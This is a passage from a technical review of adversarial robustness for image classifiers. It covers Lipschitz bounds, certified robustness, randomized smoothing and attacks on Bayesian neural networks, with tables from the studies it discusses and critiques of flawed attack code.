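A small Lipschitz constant is not necessary for robustness either. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) shows that large layer norms need not make the global Lipschitz constant large, and that a large global constant need not make the network steep near the data. These are the first two steps of the usual argument that large norms hurt robustness. The third is that steepness near the data lets small perturbations change the class.

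The first step is to construct a ReLU network with diagonal weight matrices, in which two consecutive layers have their nonzero entries in different positions. The second of these layers multiplies everything the first passes on by zero, so the network's output is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0, even though every layer's norm can be arbitrarily large.

The second step assumes that images of different classes are always more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. A neural network can then classify every image correctly under any perturbation of size up to $\varepsilon$. The network must also output clearly different values on two added regions far from all the data. As these regions move closer together, the slope between them grows without limit, but no image lies near it. The global Lipschitz constant can therefore be made arbitrarily large while the classifier stays robust to perturbations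 of size up to $\varepsilon$ on every image. The proof uses a universal approximation theorem, so it shows that such networks exist but not whether training produces them.

Liang and Huang also tested four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. Under very small $\ell_\infty$ attacks, of size at most 1/255, a ResNet-18 trained without any norm penalty had 37.0% accuracy. Strong versions of four norm-reducing methods lowered this to between 20.0% and 35.2%, while a milder setting of one method raised it to 43.2%. At 4/255, accuracy was close to zero with or without a penalty. Networks trained on attacked images are much more robust, but Liang and Huang found that their layer norms were similar to those of ordinary networks or larger.

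These measurements refute the idea that large layer norms make a network vulnerable, but they do not show that the network's overall Lipschitz constant is irrelevant. In some of the penalized networks the batch normalization factors became very large, apparently to compensate for the smaller weights, so the product over all layers may hardly have fallen. Liang and Huang also did not divide the norms by the margins, and the product of the norms can be far larger than the true constant.

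### Local constants

A one-dimensional example shows why steepness far from the data does no harm. Let a classifier choose between two classes by the sign of

$$F(x)=\max\big(-1,\min(1,100x)\big),$$

and suppose that all the data lie at or beyond 1 and −1. The Lipschitz constant is 100, so the global certificate for the point $x=1$ is $1/100=0.01$. The sign actually changes only at 0, a distance of 1 away. Between 0.01 and 1.99 the function is flat, so its local constant there is 0, and a certificate based on that region gives a radius of 0.99.

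Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a general certificate of this kind. Let $f_c$ and $f_j$ be the scores of the predicted class and a rival. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x+\delta$, the lead $f_c-f_j$ can fall by at most the length of $\delta$ times the steepest slope of $f_c-f_j$ on the way. If the line stays within distance $R$ of $x$, only slopes within that distance matter. In the Euclidean case, the certified radius is

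$$\max_{R>0}\;\min\Big\{\min_{j\ne c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\max_{\|y-x\|_2\le R}\|\nabla f_c(y)-\nabla f_j(y)\|_2},\;R\Big\}.$$

Choosing $R$ is a compromise because the guarantee cannot extend beyond $R$, but a larger $R$ may include steeper regions. The formula is exact for linear classifiers. It uses the slope of the difference between two scores, which can be small even when both scores are steep, if they rise and fall together.

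Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global Lipschitz constant is the wrong quantity in principle, because an ideal robust classifier barely changes within large regions and changes sharply between them. They instead bound the local slopes of a network with one hidden layer. Moving the network's input by a distance $R$ changes the input of a neuron with weights $u$ by at most $R\|u\|_2$, which limits the slope its activation can have. Their local bounds were up to eight times smaller than global ones. The amount of computation grows quickly as layers are added.

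In practice, a local constant helps more for some networks than for others. Tsuzuku and colleagues split the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful perturbation into three factors. They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, so the factors would change if the search missed a steeper region.

| Network | Bound ÷ global constant | Global ÷ local constant | Smallest perturbation found ÷ local certificate |
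|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Margin training | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, the certificates were weak almost entirely because the bound was loose. Knowing the exact local constants instead of the exact global one would have improved the certificates by only 13%. Margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the median length of the perturbations that fooled the ordinary network (0.97).

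Local bounds also work for averaged outputs. Within any region, the Lipschitz constant of the averaged output is at most the average of the sampled networks' Lipschitz constants there. One could therefore bound each of 100 sampled networks locally and average the bounds, which would take 100 local calculations for every image.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

Global Lipschitz constants can still be useful, even though small norms do not ensure robustness in ordinary networks. If a network's design fixes its constant at 1, a single evaluation gives a meaningful robustness certificate. Such networks use weight matrices that are orthogonal (length-preserving) or nearly so, and activations that never increase distances, which keeps the product bound at 1. Training can then focus on increasing the margin.

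Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of keeping the matrices orthogonal. The first adds a penalty for departing from orthogonality, which makes the matrices nearly orthogonal but without any guarantee. The second trains unconstrained parameters and converts them into an orthogonal matrix by a fixed formula. The third changes the training algorithm so that every update moves along the set of orthogonal matrices.

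In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use the third approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. They avoid convolutions because, on a single channel, the only convolutions that preserve all distances shift the image and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position and mixes them with orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

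The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 1-Lipschitz design from 2025. All radii are Euclidean distances, measured with pixel values between 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder collections with 100 and 1,000 classes.

| Images | Network | No perturbation | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
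| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

All of these networks except the ImageNet version of LipNeXt also trained on artificially generated images. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified accuracy. Hu and colleagues compare this with 14.2% for LiResNet, an earlier design whose training penalizes the Lipschitz bound instead of fixing it at 1.

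These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. The small radii also explain a result that Liang and Huang cite against 1-Lipschitz networks. They attacked one such network with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and its accuracy was only 8.4%, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5%. That budget allows a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, about 12 times the radius of 36/255.

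For $\ell_\infty$ budgets, current methods mostly don't use a global Lipschitz constant. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and calculates a range for every neuron, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) combine a training loss based on these ranges with one that trains the network on attacked images to match the predictions that an adversarially trained network makes on the originals. They report the best certified accuracy to date on several benchmarks for ReLU networks. Training with tighter estimates of these ranges has tended to produce worse networks, apparently because the loss becomes harder to optimize.

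A certificate can also be wrong because the program computed it incorrectly. For example, stopping power iteration early makes the computed Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a published certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance.

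### Averaging over noise in the input

Randomized smoothing also classifies with an average, but the randomness is in the input. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel, labels many noisy copies with an ordinary classifier, and predicts the most frequent label. Moving the image by $\delta$ only moves the centre of the noise. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, noisy copies of the original and moved images have almost the same distribution, so no classifier can label them very differently on average.

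Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives label $A$, and let $\Psi$ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Then $\Psi^{-1}(p_A)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the classifier's weights. When the image moves by $\delta$, this quantity falls by at most $\|\delta\|_2/\sigma$ for the leading label $A$ and rises by at most as much for the runner-up $B$. The prediction is therefore safe up to the radius

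$$\frac\sigma2\big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A)-\Psi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 0.82. For the same gap of 0.9, the weight-norm bound with $B=20$ gave a radius of 0.064.

It is hard to get such decisive probabilities from images with that much noise. Brau and colleagues also point out that each prediction needs many evaluations, and that the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence because the probabilities are estimates. The method accepts any classifier, so it also works for a Bayesian network, with the weights drawn again for each noisy copy.

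Noise in the weights gives no such guarantee in general, because moving the input does not simply shift the distribution of the weights. The first layer's biases are an exception, and they lead to a bound derived here. For a fixed $W_1$, moving the input by $\delta$ changes the first layer's values by $W_1\delta$, exactly as a shift in the biases would. Suppose the biases are independent Gaussians with standard deviations of at least $s$, and are independent of all the weights and the other biases, as in a mean-field posterior. Averaging a function with values between 0 and 1 over such noise leaves a slope of at most $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.40/s$. The averaged probability of any class therefore satisfies

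$$|g(x)-g(x')|\le\frac{0.40}{s}\,\mathbb E\|W_1\|_2\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

The bound does not depend on the later layers. For Blaas and Roberts's network under its prior, $\mathbb E\|W_1\|_2$ and $s$ are both proportional to $\alpha$, so the bound is about 13.4 at every prior variance. The spectral product bound for a class probability is about 19,000 at $\alpha^2=1$ and 1.9 at $\alpha^2=0.01$, while the true constant is zero. After training, the new bound is weak if the posterior is very certain about any of these biases. It holds for the full average, so a prediction from 100 draws satisfies it only approximately.

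### Verifying Bayesian networks directly

Another approach is to examine the sampled networks themselves. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw a network from the posterior and use an existing verification program to decide whether any input in a chosen region changes the network's output by more than a threshold. They repeat this with new draws to estimate the probability that a draw fails. By a standard bound, 738 draws are enough to estimate this probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Because each check can take a lot of computation, their procedure stops earlier when nearly all draws pass or nearly all fail.

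This measures how often a single draw is robust, but it also limits how much the average can change. If at least 95% of draws change a class probability by at most 0.1 anywhere in the region, the averaged probability changes by at most $0.95\times0.1+0.05=0.145$. A gap of 0.9 between two averaged class probabilities would then remain above 0.6.

The average can be robust even when no single draw is. If each of 100 draws is fooled by a different perturbation and by no other, every draw fails the test. But any one perturbation fools only one draw in 100, so the average is robust. Checking draws separately cannot detect this benefit of averaging.

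*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) replaces individual draws with boxes of weights, in which each weight can vary within an interval. It propagates the weight and input intervals through the network together. If every network in a box is safe, the box's posterior probability counts towards a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to decisions based on the averaged output. For example, if boxes containing 80% of the posterior always give a class a probability of at least 0.95, its averaged probability is at least 0.76, and no other class can overtake it.

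The more weights a network has, the wider the boxes must be to contain most of the probability. Blaas and Roberts's network has 29,504 weights. Under a mean-field posterior, a box extending three standard deviations either side of each mean contains only about $10^{-35}$ of the probability, because at least one weight almost always falls outside its range. A box that contains 98% has to extend five standard deviations each way, and the ranges at the output may be too wide to prove anything.

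### Fitting noisy data requires a large constant

One theorem limits how small a global constant can be, whatever method one uses to bound it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training examples with $d$-dimensional inputs and partly random labels. They prove that if a model with $p$ parameters fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

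$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The inputs have a typical length of about 1 and must come from a distribution, such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, under which smooth functions stay close to their average. The parameters must also not be extremely large.

About $n$ parameters are usually enough to fit $n$ labels, but fitting them smoothly requires about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For 5,000 images of 784 pixels, $nd$ is about 3.9 million, and Blaas and Roberts's network has about 30,000 parameters. A mean-field average has two parameters per weight, a mean and a variance, so the same reasoning suggests that it needs about half as many weights to fit the labels smoothly.

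The theorem applies only to models that fit the noise in the labels, and a strong prior can keep a model from doing so. The formula also gives no reliable number for these experiments, because MNIST labels contain little noise and the images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. A network with a large global Lipschitz constant can still be robust on the data, since its steep parts may lie where small perturbations cannot reach.

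## Experiments on weight norms and robustness in Bayesian networks

Blaas and Roberts argued that a small prior variance makes a Bayesian network robust. To test this, they trained the same network under four prior variances and attacked each version. If they are right, accuracy under attack should rise as the variance falls, at least until the network can no longer fit its data. Other researchers have penalized the expected weight norms directly, or argued that Bayesian averaging protects a network whatever its norms are.

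### Four prior variances

Blaas and Roberts used the four-layer ReLU network from the earlier examples. They trained it on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. For each dataset, they fitted a mean-field posterior to 5,000 images in 100 passes through the data and tested it on 1,000 more. Each prediction is an average over 100 draws from the posterior, and each figure in the tables is an average over five training runs with different random seeds.

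The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Blaas and Roberts ran three versions of PGD, each with 20 steps, and kept the strongest result. Two versions followed the gradient of the loss averaged over draws, where one used only the sign of each entry and the other used its value. The third attacked the single network whose weights equal the posterior means.

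They estimated each Lipschitz constant from pairs of test images,

$$\hat L=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{\|g(x_i)-g(x_j)\|}{\|x_i-x_j\|},$$

measuring the network's output $g$ in logits. The results for MNIST were as follows.

| MNIST | $\alpha^2=0.01$ | $0.1$ | $1$ | $10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 11.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Test accuracy, no attack | 10% | 94.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
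| Prior constant, $\ell_2$ | 0.0 | 0.9 | 126.2 | 13,416.7 |
| Prior constant, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 4.8 | 591.1 | 60,513.4 |
| Posterior constant, $\ell_2$ | 0.0 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Posterior constant, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 28.4 | 55.8 | 224.7 |
| Loss under attack | 2.3 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 10.0% | 23.6% | 30.9% | 20.5% |
| Predictions unchanged by the attack | 100.0% | 28.3% | 35.7% | 25.4% |

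The last row counts the images that keep their predicted class, whether or not that class is correct. FashionMNIST is harder to classify.

| FashionMNIST | $\alpha^2=0.01$ | $0.1$ | $1$ | $10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 10.5% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 87.9% |
| Test accuracy, no attack | 8.8% | 83.4% | 82.7% | 80.5% |
| Prior constant, $\ell_2$ | 0.0 | 1.7 | 203.3 | 20,818.4 |
| Prior constant, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 8.8 | 1,004.6 | 102,553.9 |
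| Posterior constant, $\ell_2$ | 0.0 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 32.3 |
| Posterior constant, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.0 | 26.8 | 75.3 | 177.4 |
| Loss under attack | 2.3 | 6.9 | 19.0 | 17.5 |
| Adversarial accuracy | 8.8% | 6.2% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Predictions unchanged by the attack | 100.0% | 16.0% | 17.1% | 18.2% |

At $\alpha^2=0.01$ the network is constant. No attack can change its predictions, and it is right about one time in ten.

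At the other three variances, the network classifies well, and its measured $\ell_2$ constant grows about ninefold from the smallest variance to the largest. Adversarial accuracy does not fall steadily as the constant grows. On MNIST it is highest at the middle variance, and on FashionMNIST it rises slightly with the variance but stays below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing.

Feng and colleagues summarize these results as a trade-off in which small prior variances make the network robust but unable to fit the data, and large ones do the opposite. The tables support this only for the constant network. Among the three networks that fit the data, the one with the smallest variance is not the most robust on either set of images.

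Some of the differences are too small to interpret. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of a single measured accuracy is about 1.4 percentage points near 25% and 0.9 points near 8%. Blaas and Roberts do not report how much the five runs varied. The seven-point difference on MNIST between $\alpha^2=0.1$ and $\alpha^2=1$ is probably real, but the difference between 8.3% and 8.8% on FashionMNIST could easily be due to chance.

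The experiment also leaves out prior variances between 0.01 and 0.1, where the MNIST network goes from guessing to 94.5% accuracy. He initialization would give a layer with 32 inputs a variance of 0.0625, which lies in this range. If some prior variance gives a good compromise between accuracy and robustness, it may be there.

### What the measured constants mean

The formula for $\hat L$ can only underestimate the true constant, since the steepest slope may lie between points outside the test set. It also measures slopes over different distances and directions from those an attacker uses. An attack with this budget moves an image by less than the distance between most MNIST images of different classes, and the attacker chooses the direction that most increases the loss, which rarely points toward another digit. The measured constants rise with the prior variance, as Blaas and Roberts predicted,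 but the true constants need not rise at the same rate.

Blaas and Roberts also do not report the weight norms of the trained networks or the value of their bound. The experiment therefore relates the prior variance to robustness, but does not show how close the bound was to the measured constants.

The prior's mean function is constant, so its true Lipschitz constant is zero, and the nonzero prior values in the tables must come from averaging a finite number of draws. Their size is consistent with this. At $\alpha^2=1$, the ten logits of one draw have a root-mean-square slope of at most about 286 between two given images, by the same coin-flip calculation as before. Averaging 100 independent draws reduces this bound to about 29. The reported 126.2 should be several times higher because it is the largest slope among about half a million pairs.

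The values also grow with the variance as sampling noise would. Multiplying the variance by ten multiplies the slope of each draw by about 100, and from $\alpha^2=1$ to $\alpha^2=10$ the reported $\ell_2$ constants grow by factors of 106 and 102. Using 10,000 draws instead of 100 would make the constants about ten times smaller. These rows therefore measure how much individual draws vary, not how smooth the prior mean is.

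### Margins and the strength of the attack

Blaas and Roberts suggest two reasons why a smaller Lipschitz constant did not increase robustness. First, an attack gives only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. Second, the prior variance may also change the margins, so that larger margins protect a steeper network.

They doubt the margin explanation because the loss under attack mostly falls as the Lipschitz constant falls. But the loss also depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose an attacked image in a two-class problem has a true-class logit 2 below the other, giving a loss of about 2.1. Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the decision unchanged but raises the loss to 20. So a lower loss may mean only that the network is less confident when it is wrong. The constant network has the lowest loss in both tables, 2.3, which is the loss of a network that gives all ten classes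 equal probability (the natural logarithm of 10).

The margins could therefore still explain the results. On MNIST, the $\ell_\infty$ constant roughly doubles between $\alpha^2=0.1$ and $\alpha^2=1$, and quadruples between 1 and 10. If typical margins more than doubled in the first step and grew less than fourfold in the second, adversarial accuracy could rise and then fall as it did. Blaas and Roberts did not report the margins, so this is a guess.

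The strength of the attack is the other uncertainty. Let $p_t$ be the probability that draw $t$ gives the true class, and $\mathcal L_t=-\log p_t$ its loss. The loss of the averaged prediction over $T$ draws has the gradient

$$\nabla\Big(-\log\frac1T\sum_t p_t\Big)=\frac{\sum_t p_t\,\nabla\mathcal L_t}{\sum_t p_t}.$$

This loss is the recommended target for attacks on randomized classifiers, and an attack on it concentrates on the draws that still favour the true class. Two of Blaas and Roberts's three attacks instead use the plain average of the gradients, which gives as much weight to draws that already misclassify the input. The adversarial accuracies in the tables may therefore be too high, perhaps by different amounts at different variances.

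The loss under attack also suggests that averaging over draws cannot help. At $\alpha^2=10$ on MNIST, the attack fools about 80% of the images. If the others contribute almost nothing to the loss, the fooled images have an average loss of about 23. If Blaas and Roberts computed this loss from averaged probabilities, the true class typically received a probability of about $10^{-10}$. In that case, none of the 100 draws can have given it more than $10^{-8}$, so all of them are confidently wrong about the same perturbed image.

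According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas's 2021 doctoral thesis compared an HMC-trained Bayesian network with an ordinary one on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

### Penalizing the expected spectral norm

Changing the prior variance affects the norms only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues instead add a penalty on the expected norms to the training loss, a method they call Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization (SEBR). The justification is a theorem about a single layer with activation $\phi$. If $\xi$ is a perturbation of the input, then

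$$\mathbb E\,\|\phi(W(x+\xi)+b)-\phi(Wx+b)\|\le\mathrm{Lip}(\phi)\;\mathbb E\|W\|_2\;\|\xi\|.$$

The theorem applies to a single layer rather than a whole network. When the layers are independent, as in a mean-field posterior, one can apply it to each layer and multiply the expected norms, but Zhang and colleagues do not do this.

Estimating $\mathbb E\|W\|_2$ during training requires sampling several matrices and running power iteration on each. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the earlier analytic bound, the norm of the matrix of means plus $c$ times three terms for the noise. They drop the unknown constant $c$ and add $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_lP_l^2$ to the loss, where $P_l$ is the resulting expression for layer $l$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They then need power iteration only for the matrix of means. With ten samples and ten rounds of power iteration, one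 pass through the training data took 410.5 seconds, compared with 1,654.8 seconds for penalizing the expected norm directly.

Zhang and colleagues say that $c$ can be ignored because it does not depend on the weights. However, $c$ multiplies only the noise terms, so dropping it changes how strongly the penalty acts on the variances compared with the means. Without $c$, $P_l$ is also not known to be an upper bound on the expected norm. Gordon's theorem shows that it is one if all the variances in a layer are equal, but trained networks rarely satisfy this condition, so a low penalty does not guarantee a low expected norm.

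In a three-layer network trained on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues estimated the expected norms by sampling throughout training. Their analytic expression stayed well above the estimates but followed the same trend. Adding the penalty lowered both, as intended.

They then attacked networks trained with and without the penalty. Besides PGD, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign. The table gives some of the results. The CIFAR-10 figures come from their supplement.

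| Images and network | Attack | $\ell_\infty$ budget | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | None | – | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| | FGSM | 0.16 | 9.0% | 43.7% |
| | PGD | 0.04 | 82.0% | 83.7% |
| | PGD | 0.16 | 4.2% | 9.5% |
| MNIST, convolutional | None | – | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| | PGD | 0.08 | 36.5% | 49.2% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | None | – | 84.4% | 78.8% |
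| | FGSM | 0.1 | 24.3% | 31.7% |
| | PGD | 0.1 | 19.2% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | None | – | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| | PGD | 0.01 | 9.7% | 16.1% |

The penalty raised accuracy under every attack in the table. Ordinary accuracy fell most on FashionMNIST, where the fully connected network lost 5.6 percentage points. Too strong a penalty made the networks fit poorly and lowered adversarial accuracy as well.

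The most impressive gain in accuracy, from 9.0% to 43.7%, appeared only under the one-step attack. With the same budget, PGD reduced the penalized network's accuracy to 9.5%. The PGD figure is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the stronger method. Adding the penalty to adversarial training also produced uneven gains. Under PGD with a budget of 0.04, the penalty lowered the MNIST accuracy of an adversarially trained Bayesian network from 92.6% to 91.9%.

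### Repeating the test with a corrected attack

Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found that the attacks were weaker than they should have been, for three reasons.

- Each gradient came from one randomly drawn network, although the classifier averages many.
- The code applied softmax twice. The second softmax treats probabilities as if they were logits, which makes the classes look much more alike. With ten classes, a network that is certain of its answer appears to give it a probability of only 0.23.
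- The step size in PGD was tens of thousands of times the budget or more. Every step therefore overshot and landed on a corner of the permitted region, so the attack could not make the small adjustments that distinguish PGD from FGSM.

They trained a fully connected network on MNIST with the penalty, corrected the attack, and set its step size to a tenth of the budget.

| Budget | Attack | Accuracy with original attack | Accuracy with corrected attack |
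|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | FGSM | 44.2% | 24.0% |
| 0.16 | PGD | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.3 | FGSM | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 3.6% | 0.04% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not significantly improve robustness. Their figures show that the penalized network is not robust at these budgets, which is what matters for using it as a defence. But the figures do not show that the penalty has no effect, because the comparison does not include a network trained without the penalty and attacked in the same corrected way. The comparison also leaves out the smallest budget, 0.04, where both networks in the original study kept most of their accuracy.

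### Gradients that cancel in the average

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) give a different argument for Bayesian robustness that does not depend on small norms. They propose that the gradients of the sampled networks cancel when averaged, which would leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

Their proof concerns the data manifold, the set of all inputs that the data source can produce. Realistic images of digits, for example, occupy only a thin part of the space of all 784-pixel images. Their assumption is that, with unlimited data and width, training reaches zero loss everywhere on this manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold.

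For any network with such a gradient, another network fits the data equally well but has the opposite gradient at the chosen point. If the prior gives both networks the same probability, they have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel. The theorem therefore assumes unlimited data, unlimited width, an uninformative prior and the exact posterior.

Having an opposite network for every network does not guarantee cancellation, because the posterior could still give more total weight to one side. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) describe the cancellation in the earlier paper as a conjecture. They prove it only for data on a linear subspace and in the infinite-width limit, where a network with a Gaussian prior becomes a Gaussian process.

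The posterior mean of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of kernel values, $\sum_i a_iK(x,x_i)$, where the $x_i$ are the training inputs. For a fully connected network, $K(x,x_i)$ depends only on the inner products $x^\top x$, $x^\top x_i$ and $x_i^\top x_i$. Suppose $x$ starts on the subspace containing the training inputs and moves a distance $t$ along a unit vector $v$ perpendicular to it. Then $x^\top x_i$ stays the same, because $v^\top x_i=0$, and $x^\top x$ grows by $t^2$, whose derivative is zero at $t=0$. The posterior mean therefore has no slope in the direction $v$ at any point of the subspace, however many training examples there are.

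This removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the data subspace. The part along the subspace vanishes only if the network also has almost no loss everywhere on the subspace. MNIST satisfies the linear assumption at most partly. The corner pixels are black in every image, so changing them moves an image perpendicular to the data, but the digits do not form a linear subspace.

A small experiment by Bortolussi and colleagues shows the cancellation at finite widths. They placed training points on a line in the plane and trained networks with one hidden layer to fit a smooth function. With 512 hidden neurons, the average gradient away from the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for networks trained with HMC, depending on the assumed noise, compared with 0.123 for an ordinary network. The gradient along the line stayed above 1 in all of them because fitting the function required it.

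### Why a zero gradient is not a bound

A gradient describes a function only at one point. The function $\cos(100t)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 100, has value 1 and slope 0 at $t=0$ but value $-1$ at $t\approx0.031$. A classifier that decides by the sign of this function has a zero gradient at $t=0$ and an adversarial example very close by.

A zero gradient would guarantee some robustness if we also knew how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient has a Lipschitz constant of at most $H$, then moving a distance $r$ from a point with zero gradient changes the output by at most $\tfrac12Hr^2$. Neither theorem provides such an $H$. In the Gaussian process above, the slope away from the subspace is proportional to $t$, so it generally becomes nonzero as soon as the input leaves the subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues plot this slope and find that it depends strongly on the assumed noise.

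An attacker can also easily get around a zero gradient by starting PGD from a random point within the budget, where the gradient is usually not zero. Blaas and Roberts started their attacks on the averaged prediction this way because of the zero-gradient result. Even at the image itself, averaging over finitely many draws leaves a small gradient, and FGSM uses only its sign. Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny gradient could still produce a successful attack if its sign is meaningful.

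### Standard attacks on Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory on 500 images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1, and computed each gradient from 250 draws. On MNIST, a network trained with HMC was 96.0% accurate under FGSM and 97.0% accurate under PGD. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.1 reduced accuracy further, to 85.0%.

They took the success of the random attack as evidence that gradients had become useless to an attacker. It is also a sign of a faulty attack, because a working gradient attack should do at least as much damage as random changes of the same size, and PGD should do at least as much as FGSM. Accuracy under PGD was even slightly higher than the roughly 95% the network achieved on ordinary test images.

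Feng and colleagues found several errors in the code. It averaged the gradients of the draws' losses instead of differentiating the loss of the averaged prediction, and it applied softmax twice. The networks also produced such large logits that rounding turned many gradients into exact zeros. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while constructing the attack, which restores usable gradients without changing any draw's predicted class. They then tested the resulting images on the original network. PGD with 40 steps reduced the HMC network's accuracy from 95.9% to 2.2% and a mean-field network's accuracy from 97.4% to 0.07%.

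These figures are not directly comparable with the originals because the re-test used a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.1. They show that gradient-based attacks can find adversarial examples for the networks, but not how much accuracy would remain at the smaller budget.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four Bayesian methods: HMC, mean-field inference, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches neurons off at random when predicting, and function-space variational inference, which places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights. Their attacks tried to increase the loss of the averaged prediction, averaging over 10 draws at each attack step and 100 for the final classification.

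| Training method | MNIST, no attack | PGD, 0.3 | FashionMNIST, no attack | PGD, 0.1 | CIFAR-10, no attack | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| Mean-field | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| Function-space | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% | 93.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% | 93.5% | 4.7% |

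The experiments use small convolutional networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. HMC was too slow for the ResNet-18s. None of the Bayesian networks is meaningfully more robust than the ordinary one.

At these budgets, almost any network without adversarial training fails completely, so a modest advantage for Bayesian networks would not show in the table. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks with smaller budgets while varying the prior variance, the learning rate and other settings. Accuracy depended heavily on these settings and on the random seed, but the Bayesian networks still had no clear advantage. This result is directly relevant to Blaas and Roberts's question, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of the prior variance.

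Bortolussi and colleagues report new tests on MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, in a revised version of their paper. The results below are for networks with one hidden layer of 512 neurons.

| Training method | No attack | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% |
| Mean-field | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% |

PGD is now stronger than FGSM, as it should be, and the HMC network still seems far more robust than the ordinary one. Bortolussi and colleagues also found the Bayesian networks more robust to ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network. However, the gradient attacks, as they describe them, still average the gradients of the draws' losses, which is the weaker method. Feng and colleagues tested different architectures at small budgets, so the two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. Testing these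 networks with an attack on the loss of the averaged prediction would settle the question.

The same kinds of error have affected other work. Feng and colleagues report that a 2021 method for training Bayesian networks with certified robustness appeared to give an HMC network 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST under an attack budget of 0.1. After they corrected the attack, accuracy was about 6%.

### Attacks on uncertainty

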